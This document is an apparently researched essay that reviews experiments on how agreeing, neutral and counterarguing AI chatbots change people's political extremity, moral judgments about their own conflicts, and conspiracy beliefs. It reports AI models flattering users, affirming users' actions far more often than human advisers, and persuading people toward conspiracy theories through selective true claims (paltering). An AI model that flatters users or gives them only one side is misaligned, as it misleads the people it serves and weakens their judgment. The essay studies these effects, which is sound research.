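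In this experiment the slant did not depend on what participants already thought, so the experiment measured persuasion, not the effect of an AI that takes the user's side. Few people have firm views on ranked-choice voting, and flattery may have more influence when people have little else to base an opinion on. But in both experiments most of the change appears to come from the selection of information, with a flattering manner adding a little in one and nothing in the other.

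People who had already come across ranked-choice voting were less affected by both the slant and the tone. Persuasive arguments theory predicts the weaker effect of slant. People who believed that machines in general are accurate and objective were more susceptible to slanted information, but people who already trusted AI were less susceptible.

If agreeing assistants make views more extreme mainly by giving one-sided information, making them less gushing would not help much. A dry assistant that listed five good reasons for the user's view and none against it could make her nearly as extreme as a flattering one. She would also find the omissions harder to notice than flattery, because the reply wouldn't show what it left out. Participants in Rathje's experiments rated the agreeing chatbots as unbiased.

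### People's view of themselves

Rathje and colleagues report that talking with an agreeing chatbot also made participants more likely to rate themselves as better than average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy.

Higher self-ratings of intelligence and empathy are better evidence of overconfidence than the rise in certainty, because a short political chat cannot have improved either trait. Any increase made the ratings less accurate on average, unless people had been underrating themselves before the chat. Research on self-assessment has mostly found that people overrate themselves on traits like these.

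A chatbot that leaves its users feeling above average takes away their reason to adopt a stronger position. Flattery might therefore weaken social comparison, if it operates at all in such conversations, although nobody has tested this.

### When the chatbot belongs to a party

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, found no difference in how extreme people's views were after talking with agreeing or disagreeing chatbots. They mainly studied how people feel about the two American parties. People from opposing parties usually disagree, so it is hard to tell whether party or disagreement causes a conversation's effects. Researchers can separate the two with a chatbot, which can play a Republican who either shares or rejects a Democrat's view of tariffs.

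In September 2025, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each picked a political issue that mattered to them and described their position in at least 100 characters. The AI model GPT-4.1 summarized the position, and participants could correct the summary before rating how much they agreed with it. They also estimated how much Democrats and Republicans would agree with it. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that presented itself as a member of their own party or the other one and either agreed or disagreed with them. After at most four exchanges, participants answered the same questions again.

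Kim and colleagues used the agreeing chatbot from the participant's own party as the baseline for comparing the other three groups, because they reasoned that most political conversation is between people who share a party and a view. Affective polarization, measured as the difference in warmth towards the two parties, averaged 47.5 points before the chat.

| Chatbot's party and stance | Affective polarization | Main reason for the change | Extremity of own position |
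|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagrees | 3.1 points lower | Less warmth towards own party | No detectable difference |
| Other party, agrees | 5.3 points lower | More warmth towards the other party | No detectable difference |
| Other party, disagrees | 3.0 points lower | More warmth towards the other party | No detectable difference |

The last of the three changes in affective polarization is doubtful. It disappeared when the researchers looked only at people who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance, and the researchers suspect that it partly reflects an instruction to stay civil. The other two changes are more reliable, and they came with a smaller perceived gap between the parties. Participants thought the parties were 4.6 points closer on their issue after hearing a member of their own party disagree, and 9.6 points closer after hearing a member of the other party agree.

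So the effect of agreement on partisan feeling depended on its source. Agreement from a supposed opponent made people warmer towards the other side than agreement from a supposed ally did. An ordinary assistant doesn't claim to support a party, but a user who suspects that it leans left or right may respond similarly to its agreement.

### What the missing difference means

This experiment can't rule out that agreeing chatbots make people more extreme, because it had no group without a political chat. All four chatbots may have made people more extreme, or none of them. Conlon and Schwardmann did include a no-chat group, and they found that greater sycophancy mainly weakened an assistant's tendency to bring opposed people's views closer together.

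The result is still hard to reconcile with that of Rathje and colleagues, whose figures show a difference of about 5 points between the agreeing and counterarguing groups. Kim and colleagues also compared agreement with disagreement, with around 500 people in each group. Their estimates of how close participants felt to each party on the issue had a margin of error of roughly 2 points either way. If their ratings of people's own positions were about as precise and used a similar scale, a difference of 5 points should have been visible.

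Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Rathje and colleagues assigned the topic, while Kim's participants chose an issue they cared about and had probably heard more of the arguments on it. The chatbots may also have supplied different amounts of information. A chatbot playing a fellow Democrat may talk mostly about what it believes and why. If it offers few facts, we would expect little change, based on Rathje's third experiment.

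The way Kim and colleagues measured positions may matter most. Participants rated their agreement with a summary of their own opinion, which they had just checked and could edit. Most people will agree strongly with such a summary, so an agreeing AI can't raise their rating much further. The disagreeing chatbots had plenty of room to lower the ratings but failed to do so. People may be reluctant to back away from a statement in their own words a few minutes after approving it, and more willing to change their answer to a general question about gun control.

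Neither experiment is clearly a better guide to everyday conversations. Rathje's has a control group and a standard question that leaves more room for views to change, while Kim's let people choose their own issues, which is closer to how they use an assistant. Both surveyed Americans in 2025, when many political issues in the US were closely tied to party. People in countries where gun control or healthcare is not a partisan matter may know fewer of the arguments, and their views could be easier to change. Both experiments also used short conversations with models that have since been overtaken, and newer ones may produce better arguments for whichever side their instructions favour.

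### A month later

Kim and colleagues invited everyone back at least four weeks later for what looked like an unrelated study. Of the original participants, 1,627 (82 per cent) took part, and dropout did not differ detectably between the groups. The differences in warmth towards the parties had disappeared, as had nearly all the differences in how people perceived the two sides. The exception was that people who had talked with a disagreeing member of their own party still saw that party as further from their own position, by 3.9 points.

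The follow-up does not show how long an increase in extremity would last, because the groups had not differed in extremity to begin with. It is still a reason to be cautious about effects that researchers measure within minutes of a single chat, as Rathje and colleagues did. Changes in feelings about a party may fade at a different rate from changes in positions on an issue. If someone becomes more opposed to gun control because she learned three new facts, the change might last as long as she remembers them or the conclusion she drew from them.

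### Taking the conversation to other people

People may use a chatbot to prepare for an argument with a friend, and its effect on that conversation could matter as much as its effect on their own attitude ratings. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, had 83 people discuss a social issue with a chatbot and then, by text, with another person. One chatbot consistently reinforced the participant's views, another consistently opposed them, and a third was balanced.

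People who prepared with the opposing chatbot changed their opinions more than people in the other two groups, even though they trusted it less. This fits the idea that people learn most from arguments they haven't heard. The reinforcing chatbot's clearest effect was that people who used it were more likely to use agreeable expressions with their human partner afterwards.

This may seem surprising, since talking with an agreeing AI might be expected to make people more combative. Song and colleagues had noted beforehand that people tend to adapt to how their conversation partners talk, and their participants may have carried the chatbot's style into the next conversation. Feeling secure in their own view could also make it easier for people to be gracious.

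The experiment is weak evidence about extremity. It averaged fewer than 30 people per group, so it could reliably detect only fairly large differences, and its baseline was the balanced chatbot, which may have moved opinions too. A change of opinion can also be towards the midpoint or away from it. The effect on people's manner might matter more, depending on whom they talk to next. A more agreeable tone could help opponents listen to each other, but it could also lead people who already agree to echo each other more. In Brauer and colleagues' groups, such echoing went with a stronger link between repeating an opinion and holding it more extremely.

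## Are moral judgments moved in the same way as political opinions?

Rathje and colleagues asked people about gun control, abortion, immigration and healthcare. Some participants probably saw these issues as matters of right and wrong, and others as questions about which policy works best. Research on moral conviction suggests that people who see an issue in moral terms are harder to influence. But most of that research concerns how people respond to disagreement, so it may not apply to an AI that agrees with them.

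### Resistance to a majority

According to Skitka and colleagues, people conform to a group mainly because they want its members to accept them, or because they are unsure what is right and look to others for guidance. Moral conviction should weaken both motives. People prefer to keep their distance from those who disagree with them on an issue they moralize (in some experiments they sat farther away), so they need those people's approval less. They also experience their position much like a fact, so they have little need for the group's guidance.

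Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka (2012), in *Opposing torture*, tested this on 163 American undergraduates who opposed waterboarding and similar treatment of suspected terrorists. Each student sat at a computer and expected to discuss the subject with four others, whose opinions appeared on the screen one by one. The student answered last, then once more in private. The researchers had made up the other four. For some students all four supported torture, while for the rest one of the four slightly opposed it.

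Students with stronger moral convictions moved less towards supporting torture. Each extra point on a five-point measure of moral conviction was associated with about 0.3 points less movement, on a scale from −3 (strongly oppose) to 3 (strongly support). This held after the researchers accounted for students' certainty, their religious conviction and how important the issue was to them.

But 80 per cent of the students expressed weaker opposition in front of the group than they had before the experiment, and average opposition fell from −2.28 to −0.20. Their private answers were almost the same as their public ones, so they were not just being polite. Novak and Skitka cite this experiment as evidence that moral convictions are "relatively uninfluenced by fellow group members", which seems too strong. Moral conviction explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in students' answers after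 accounting for the other measures. Having one lukewarm ally in the group made a bigger difference, of almost 0.9 points.

The ally may be the part of the experiment most relevant to AI. A vegetarian whose whole family thinks she is being silly might keep her view more easily if an assistant tells her she is right. An experiment that measures her attitude straight after the chat, before she faces her family again, would miss this effect.

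Other studies of conformity on moral questions have had mixed results. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* describes an experiment in which people followed the majority's opinion on moral dilemmas, but it concludes that moral norms are harder to shift than other norms. Opposition may even strengthen some people's resolve. Aramovich and colleagues describe earlier research in which students with strong moral convictions said they were more willing to speak out on an issue after learning that most other students disagreed with them, though the effect did not appear in their behavior.

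### What should happen when the AI agrees?

Moral attitudes may resist counterargument but still become more extreme when others agree. Someone who sees her view as a fact has a reason to dismiss people who deny it, but not those who confirm it. She might accept every new argument for her side and reject most arguments against it. A counterarguing AI would then have little effect on her, while an agreeing AI would make her more extreme.

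Another possibility is that moral attitudes have little room to become more extreme. The students who opposed torture started at an average of −2.28 on a scale that ended at −3, so they could move only 0.72 points towards greater opposition but more than 5 points the other way. People with strong moral convictions also tend to be more confident that they are right, so their certainty may already be near its maximum. An agreeing AI may also have few new arguments to offer them, as on any familiar issue.

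These predictions concern extremity and certainty, but an agreeing AI could also increase moral conviction. Skitka and colleagues describe moral piggybacking, in which people connect something they had not seen as a moral issue to a moral belief they already hold. For example, a man might avoid meat because he dislikes the taste, and also believe that killing is wrong. If an assistant points out the connection while praising his diet, he may start to see eating meat as wrong. His rating of meat might hardly change, because he already disliked it.

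Moral conviction and extremity may also increase for different reasons. In the studies that Skitka and colleagues review, emotions predicted later changes in moral conviction more reliably than beliefs about harms and benefits did. In Rathje's third experiment, one-sided facts caused the change in extremity, and validation without facts seemed to add little. An emotional reply might increase moral conviction more than a list of facts would, but that experiment did not test this.

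It might also matter less for moral attitudes that a chatbot doesn't belong to the user's group. In three studies covering six issues, Novak and Skitka asked people whether their attitudes expressed their individual identity or their ties to a group. Only seeing an attitude as an expression of individual identity independently predicted moral conviction. If people hold moral views mainly as a matter of personal conscience, social comparison may not do much to make those views more extreme, with or without an AI.

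### How often assistants side with the user

The largest body of evidence on AI and moral judgment comes from Cheng and colleagues, who studied conflicts between people, such as a quarrel with a relative or a flatmate. They first tested 11 AI models on about 3,000 requests for personal advice, and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did.

Human advisers affirmed the user in 39 per cent of cases. In their preprint, Cheng and colleagues plot each model's result as a difference from that rate, which suggests that the gap is in percentage points. If so, the models affirmed users in nearly 90 per cent of cases. But these rates count only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved of the user's action. For a typical model, fewer than a third of the replies to these requests did so. Many of the others just answered the question, which a user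 may also take as approval.

The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models cleared 51 per cent of them. This does not by itself show a bias towards the user, because a model choosing at random between the two verdicts would also have cleared half of the posters. To show a bias, the researchers would need to check how often the same models condemned people whom the community had cleared.

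A third set of statements described actions that could harm the user or someone else. The models endorsed the action in 47 per cent of the replies that took a clear position. Together, the results for advice requests and harmful actions are good evidence that the models were too ready to approve. But the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Conflicts with other people

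Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to see how such replies affect users. In one, 804 people read a post about a conflict and imagined they had written it. The researchers chose four posts for which Reddit users had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had not. Participants read a reply that either defended the writer's behaviour or explained why it was wrong.

Another experiment asked 800 people to recall a dispute from their own lives that closely resembled one of four examples, such as excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business. Each person then discussed the dispute with a chatbot over eight rounds. The agreeing AI had instructions to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", while the comparison AI was told to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable.

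Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been. They also rated whether they should apologize, do something to make things better or change something about themselves, and the researchers combined these ratings into a measure of willingness to repair the relationship.

| Experiment | Belief in being right, agreeing AI compared with disapproving AI | Willingness to repair, agreeing AI compared with disapproving AI |
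|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict (804 people) | 2.04 points higher | 1.45 points lower |
| Real conflict (800 people) | 1.04 points higher | 0.49 points lower |

These differences are larger than those in Rathje's political experiments. A difference of 1.04 points is about 17 per cent of the scale's range, while Rathje's agreeing and counterarguing groups ended about 5 points apart in extremity, or 10 per cent of its possible range. The smaller effects for real conflicts are probably a better guide to everyday use, since people know far more about their own quarrels than about a story they have just read.

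The published paper also tested whether it matters who appears to give the advice. The effects persisted after the researchers accounted for whether participants thought the reply came from an AI or a person, and for whether it sounded friendly or machine-like. So there was probably nothing special about approval from a machine. (Participants also trusted the agreeing AI more, which matters for the kind of assistant people choose.)

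The agreeing AI may have changed people's moral judgments by giving them selective information. It was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or to consider how that person saw things. This resembles Rathje's finding about one-sided facts, but Cheng and colleagues did not vary the information separately from the approval, so they cannot tell which of the two changed people's minds.

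### Being right about a quarrel and holding a moral attitude

These experiments measured how people judged their own conduct, not how extreme their moral attitudes were. Suppose a woman believes it is wrong to read other people's messages, but has read her sister's. If an assistant persuaded her that she had no choice because she was worried about her sister's safety, she would rate herself as more in the right. Her attitude to reading other people's messages might stay the same, or become less strict because she has accepted an exception.

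She also has a stake in the answer, because being in the right spares her guilt and an awkward apology. Someone who asks an assistant about the death penalty usually has less to gain from hearing that he is right, apart from the pleasure of agreement. This difference could make people more receptive to approval of their own behaviour than of their opinions.

Judging by the percentages Cheng and colleagues report, people who read the disapproving reply to an imagined conflict rated how right the writer was at about 3.3 out of 7 on average, while people who read the approving reply gave about 5.3. These averages fall on opposite sides of the midpoint, so the replies seem to have changed many people's verdicts rather than strengthened verdicts they had already reached, which is another difference from attitude extremity.

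The agreeing AI in Cheng and colleagues' real-conflict experiment may have been closer to an ordinary assistant than the one in Rathje's experiments. The researchers checked that it endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. But in Rathje's first experiment, GPT-4o without instructions did not make political attitudes significantly more extreme. The same model may give balanced answers about gun control but agree with a user about a quarrel with her sister, perhaps because it is given only her account of what happened.

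### Did agreement raise confidence, or did disapproval lower it?

In Cheng's experiment, the comparison AI told people that they had behaved badly. The experiment had no neutral group and no ratings from before the chat, so it cannot show how much of the 1.04-point difference for real conflicts came from agreement and how much from disapproval.

In a University of Michigan study, 482 adults judged three interpersonal dilemmas, and an AI either agreed or disagreed with their judgments. Agreement raised their confidence, but disagreement did not significantly lower it, as we would expect if moral judgments resist counterargument but strengthen with agreement. In Rathje's results for politics, by contrast, an agreeing AI raised extremity about as much as a counterarguing AI lowered it.

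However, the Michigan study measured confidence, not extremity. Disagreement may also have had an effect even though the study found no significant drop. Showing that agreement had a larger effect would require comparing the two changes directly.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, found less reason for concern. In the main experiment, people who used an agreeing AI became less satisfied with their social lives than people who used a neutral one. To test whether the agreeing AI had turned users against the people they were in conflict with, the researchers ran another experiment with 1,099 participants. After a single conversation about a conflict, those who had talked with an agreeing AI did not blame the other person more than those who had talked with a neutral AI, and they were no less inclined to take the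 other person's perspective.

The different comparison group may explain why Cheng found such large effects and this experiment found none. A neutral AI is less likely to make a user feel guilty than one that condemns her. If much of the difference in Cheng's experiments came from people backing down when the AI disapproved, it would shrink with a neutral AI as the comparison. The Michigan result counts against this explanation, since disagreement had no clear effect there.

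The experiments also asked about different things, and feeling more in the right is not the same as blaming the other person more. An agreeing AI could make the woman who read her sister's messages more confident that she did the right thing, as in the Michigan study, without making her blame her sister. She might still understand why her sister is angry.

Other results from Ibrahim and colleagues are consistent with at most a modest effect on certainty. In one experiment, 391 people discussed a personal situation with an agreeing or neutral AI, and rated the agreeing one better at giving them confidence and clarity about what to do next. In the main experiment, users of the agreeing AI felt surer of their perspective than users of a challenging AI, but no surer than users of a neutral one. On the evidence so far, people feel more in the right after approval than after disapproval, but it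 is much less clear that approval makes them surer than a balanced conversation would.

### Chatbots that argue for a moral position

In two experiments from 2026, chatbots changed people's moral judgments by arguing for a particular position. Neither experiment tested an AI that agrees with whatever the user thinks, but both are relevant to whether moral judgments are too fixed to change.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even if they lead to good results. The other argued from utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. In the first of two experiments, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and judged it again. Two weeks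 after that, they judged all 20 again on their own.

The researchers scored people's deontological and utilitarian inclinations separately. The scoring method starts from two kinds of dilemma. In one kind, harming someone produces the best overall outcome, and in the other it does not. In its standard form, the method assumes that a person decides on the basis of consequences with probability U, and otherwise rejects the harmful act with probability D. This gives two equations:

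- Share of harmful acts rejected when harm does not produce the best outcome = U + (1 − U) × D
- Share of harmful acts rejected when harm does produce the best outcome = (1 − U) × D

Suppose a person rejects 90 per cent of harmful acts when harm does not produce the best outcome and 50 per cent when it does. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives a utilitarian score (U) of 0.40. Her deontological score (D) is the second rate divided by 1 − U, which is 0.50 divided by 0.60, or about 0.83. She scores fairly high on both, which a single scale from deontology to utilitarianism could not show.

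Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued for and left the other unchanged. After the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. In the second experiment, the changes carried over to people's views on social and political policies.

These effects are large, but each participant had discussed 20 dilemmas in one session, exchanging about 50 messages with the chatbot. Participants also judged the same dilemmas every time, so some may have remembered their conclusions about particular cases without adopting the principle behind them. The results on policies suggest that at least some of the change extended beyond those cases.

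Each chatbot argued for its principle regardless of the participant's view, so it agreed with some participants and disagreed with others. Lyu and colleagues report average changes, which do not show whether people who already leaned toward the principle became more extreme or people who leaned against it moved toward it. Splitting the results by participants' initial scores would bring the experiment closer to a test of the effect of agreement.

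The other experiment is small, and its persuasive chatbot always argued against the participant's initial judgment. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 53 young people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various actions were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. Each person discussed four cases with the persuasive chatbot and four with a chatbot that avoided moral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the person's rating was above the midpoint of 5, and for a stricter judgment if it was below.

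| What the chatbot argued for | Average rating before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Stricter judgment (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

Ratings moved towards the midpoint in both cases, so judgments became less extreme. Teng and colleagues say the effect grew over the two weeks, but the change after the first day was too small to distinguish from chance.

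Some movement towards the middle would be likely even without persuasion, because people who happen to give an unusually high or low rating often give a more ordinary one the next time. The average rating in the control condition stayed close to 5.5, but high ratings falling and low ratings rising would cancel out in that average. The researchers report that further analyses ruled out this explanation for the movement.

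The experiment counts against the idea that people simply resist counterargument on moral questions. But few people have a settled conviction about a manager they have just read about, and the researchers did not measure how strongly participants saw each case as a moral issue. Participants' views may have been more like opinions about ranked-choice voting than convictions about abortion. The conversations also had little consistent effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoer, which suggests that changing one moral judgment does not always change related ones.

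### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies shows whether an agreeing AI makes moral attitudes more extreme. Cheng's and the Michigan experiments tested the effect of agreement, but only on judgments about particular conflicts. Lyu's and Teng's experiments measured broader principles and judgments of strangers, but used chatbots that had a fixed aim. Rathje's tested agreement on general attitudes, some of which people moralize, but the published results do not separate people who hold those attitudes with moral conviction from people who don't. Conlon and Schwardmann compare moral with non-moral decisions, using assistants closer to the ones people ordinarily use.

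A direct test would recruit people on both sides of several issues and first ask how far each person sees each issue as a matter of right and wrong. It would then randomly assign them to an agreeing AI, a counterarguing AI, a neutral AI or no conversation, and measure extremity, certainty and moral conviction afterwards. If moral attitudes become more extreme under agreement but resist counterargument, people with strong moral convictions should move away from the midpoint after talking with the agreeing AI and stay where they were after talking with the counterarguing one. If their attitudes are already too extreme to move further, the agreeing AI should affect them less than it affects people who see the same issue as a practical matter. Researchers could run part of this test by adding two or three questions about moral conviction to Rathje's design.

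Researchers would also have to check that the chatbots behave the same way on moral and non-moral subjects. In one of the studies by Rehani and colleagues, readers rated chatbots' uncritical agreement on a scale from 1 to 5. An agreeing chatbot scored about the same in moral conversations (4.4) as in personal ones (4.6). A challenging chatbot scored 2.4 in moral conversations and 3.0 in personal ones, so it apparently pushed back harder on moral subjects. An experiment that compared only these two chatbots might find a bigger difference on moral subjects just because the challenging chatbot argued more forcefully about them.

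Rehani and colleagues used 838 real conversations, supplied by Rathje, in which people discussed moral and personal matters with these chatbots. They report how readers and AI models rated the chatbots, but not whether the users' attitudes changed.

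## What happens when the AI argues against the user?

In Rathje's first experiment, a counterarguing AI made people's views on gun control slightly less extreme. Research on arguing with people through a chatbot began with conspiracy theories, and it found effects several times larger than Rathje's. One might have expected little effect, because people with firm opinions have usually heard the other side and have answers ready. Conspiracy theories seemed the hardest case, because many psychologists thought people believe them to satisfy needs, such as a need for certainty or control, that evidence does not meet.

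### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory talk with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. The procedure had five steps, and many later experiments have copied it:

1. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing, and their evidence for it, in their own words.
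2. The model condensed this into one sentence. Participants rated the sentence from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true), and the researchers excluded anyone who answered below 50.
3. The researchers randomly assigned 60 per cent of participants to discuss the theory and the rest to chat about something unrelated, such as firefighters or pets.
4. The conversation lasted three rounds, or about eight minutes. For those discussing the theory, the model received their reasons and their rating, along with instructions to talk them out of it.
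5. Participants rated the same sentence again straight afterwards. In the first of the two main experiments they did so again 10 days and two months later.

The fourth step set the method apart from earlier attempts at correction. Believers in the same theory often rely on different evidence, and a standard leaflet addresses only some of it. With this method, someone who doubts the official account of the September 11 attacks because of how one building fell would get an explanation of that collapse.

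Belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and 12.3 points more in the second. Belief had not recovered after two months. A professional fact-checker reviewed 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true.

Everyone started above 50, the midpoint of the belief scale, so a fall towards 50 made people less extreme as well as less convinced. But in the first experiment, 27 per cent of those who argued with the AI ended below 50, and moving further below it made them more extreme again. The average fall in belief was therefore larger than the average fall in extremity.

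The effect was also smaller for people who considered the theory more important to their view of the world. Among those who called it extremely important, the effect was about 6 points, with a margin of error that reached almost to zero.

### Facts, rapport and the messenger

GPT-4 Turbo was both courteous and well informed, so its manner could have contributed to the effect. In *Just the facts* (2025), the same three researchers gave each of 1,297 people one of eight versions of the conversation. The AI still persuaded people when the researchers announced that it was there to change their minds or asked them to debate it. It also persuaded them when it kept its answers short or offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when the AI had to persuade people without giving any counterevidence.

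Rand told Nieman Lab, a publication about journalism, that leaving out the politeness and rapport-building made no difference either. People who trusted AI less changed their beliefs less, but even those who strongly distrusted it changed them somewhat.

In an experiment on antisemitic conspiracy theories, disapproval alone did little to change people's beliefs. For *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one such theory. Some argued about their belief with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some chatted with it about working from home, and a third group just read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. The argument lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the unrelated chat and 9.3 points more than the statement, so the statement lowered belief by only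 about 4 points more than the chat.

This agrees with Rathje's third experiment, where agreeing and disagreeing chatbots had different effects only when they supplied facts. It also makes it unlikely that people were simply giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, because the statement made that answer at least as obvious as the argument did.

Rabb and colleagues estimate that roughly half of the original effect remained about five weeks later. Belief among those who had argued with the AI averaged 82 at the start, 67 straight after the conversation and 70 at the follow-up. Belief in the control group had also drifted down by then, so the drop from 82 to 70 overstates the lasting effect.

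Two experiments tested whether people accept correction from an AI because it belongs to no party and they don't lose face by conceding to it. In both, participants talked with an AI, and only what they were led to believe about it varied. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking with an AI and others that it was an expert. Belief in conspiracies fell by about the same amount in both groups.

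In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) expected a chatbot to reduce belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when it was labelled as an AI than when it was labelled as a person, but they found the reverse. Compared with a control group, belief fell by about 8 points when participants thought they were talking with an AI and by about 14 when they thought they were talking with a person, such as a journalist or a student. Participants also rated the supposed person as more neutral. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking with a human. If suspicious people are also harder to persuade, this would make the human label look more effective than it was, although those 87 had started with similar levels of belief.

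The two experiments had different results on whether the AI label matters, perhaps because people are warier of AI on medical questions, or have become warier of it in general. The label did not make the AI more persuasive in either experiment. Cheng and colleagues also found that approval had no more effect when it came from a machine.

### The same method can raise belief

In all these experiments the AI argued against theories that are mostly false, so it could have succeeded because it was mostly right. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had the AI argue for conspiracy theories as well as against them. Across three experiments, 2,724 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about, which meant rating it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a version of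 GPT-4o that argued for the theory or one that argued against it.

| Version of the model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer restrictions than usual | +13.7 points | −12.1 points |
| Ordinary | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Ordinary, with an instruction to use only accurate arguments | +4.8 points | −11.2 points |

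Every group in the experiments had a conversation about the theory, so each figure may include some change that would have happened without one. But such drift cannot explain why belief rose in one group and fell in the other, moving the two groups nearly 26 points apart in the first experiment.

Without the instruction about accuracy, the model was on average roughly as good at promoting the theories as at refuting them. But in the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8 per cent of those who heard the case for it. Arguments for a theory more often persuaded people that it might have some truth to it.

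Participants preferred the AI that promoted the theory. They found it more cooperative and its arguments stronger, said it gave them more new information, and trusted AI more afterward. They had picked theories they half believed, so this AI confirmed their suspicions and the other challenged them, yet they rated the two as equally unbiased.

The instruction to be accurate weakened the model's case for the theories. In about 15 per cent of conversations, the model failed to make the case. Often it began by supporting the theory, brought up accurate information, and ended by arguing against it. Belief fell by 14 points in these conversations. When the model did make the case, it was still much less persuasive than it had been without the instruction.

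But it could still raise belief with true statements, by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out their context, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. This is a bigger problem on moral questions, where an accuracy rule excludes fewer arguments. The rule favoured one side here because most of the theories were false. Everything an agreeing AI tells Ana about crowded barns may be true, and so may everything it tells Omar about nutrition or farmers' livelihoods. An assistant could therefore obey the rule and still give each of them only one side.

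These participants also began near the middle of the scale, at about 55 on average. For someone at 50, a 12-point push in either direction makes their attitude more extreme. So a counterarguing AI moderates people because it pushes them back from a position they already hold, but an equally persuasive AI can push an undecided person toward either end. The AI's position and the user's starting point matter more than the fact that the argument comes from a chatbot.

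A correction reversed the new beliefs. In the first experiment, after an AI had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them and had another AI correct its false claims. Belief fell by 17.7 points, to slightly below where it had started. But the correction came within minutes, from researchers who had just admitted to the deception, and users misled by an assistant in ordinary life get no such notice.

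### Opposing people's most extreme political views

*Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) comes closest to testing whether an AI that argues against users makes their attitudes less extreme. In two experiments in early 2025, 1,035 Americans rated their positions on aid to Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy on 11-point scales, where the most extreme answers were 5 points from the middle. Participants then wrote a few sentences about the issue on which their position was most extreme, and a chatbot built on GPT-4o-mini argued against that position. A control group talked with a chatbot about firefighters.

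One of the chatbots that argued against participants was firm and direct. Another acknowledged the participant's view, hedged its own claims and asked questions, as a good listener would. The first experiment also had a version that acknowledged and hedged but didn't ask questions.

Extremity fell by about 0.27 standard deviations more with the listening chatbot than in the control group, and by 0.28 more with the firm one. Each difference is roughly 0.3 points out of a possible 5, or 6 per cent of the range. The counterarguing AI in Rathje's first experiment had a similar effect, lowering extremity by a little under 5 per cent of the range. The evidence is weaker than the pooled figures suggest, because the first of the pooled experiments found no significant difference in extremity between the groups when analysed alone.

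Without the control group, the effect would have looked about twice as large. Across all groups, extremity dropped by 0.55 points in one experiment and 0.63 in the other. Some drift towards the middle was likely, because the researchers had picked each person's most extreme answer.

Manner made no detectable difference to extremity, but it did affect how people felt about their opponents. After talking with the listening chatbot, participants were warmer towards people who disagreed with them than the control group was. They also showed more intellectual humility, meaning that they were readier to accept that they might be wrong about the issue. The firm chatbot left people colder than the one that talked about firefighters. Argument can therefore make someone's position more moderate while making her dislike the other side more. (None of this shows how long the effects lasted, since Hruschka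 and Appel took their last measurements right after the chat.)

Argyle and colleagues (2025) also found that AI-written messages moderated some people's positions but had weaker and less consistent effects on how much democratic respect people were willing to show their opponents.

### Does it have to be a conversation?

In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (2025), the economist Johannes Walter tested whether AI arguments can bring opposing camps together, and for how long. Walter recruited 811 Americans with opposing views on US support for Ukraine. One version of GPT-4o tried to move participants towards the midpoint of a seven-point scale, using different arguments for each side. The gap between liberals and conservatives narrowed by 15 per cent, from 1.86 to 1.58 points. A month later, in a survey disguised as an unrelated study, participants' positions were still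 less extreme than the comparison group's.

The comparison group's chatbot was nominally neutral, but it was instructed to make participants feel validated and leave more confident in their position. That is close to an agreeing AI that gives approval without arguing a case. The gap between liberals and conservatives did not change in this group, which fits Rathje's finding that validation without facts had little effect.

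In a second experiment, on immigration, 838 people either talked with the AI, talked with a person who would earn a dollar for moderating the participant's view, or read the same arguments as a plain list. People enjoyed the AI conversation most, but it was no more effective at reducing extremity than the other two methods, and the average fall was largest for the list. Everyone received some form of persuasion, so some of the fall may have happened without it, but the comparison between the methods is more trustworthy. Argyle and colleagues likewise found that neither tailoring a message to its reader nor letting the reader discuss it with the AI added much to the effect of a single generic message.

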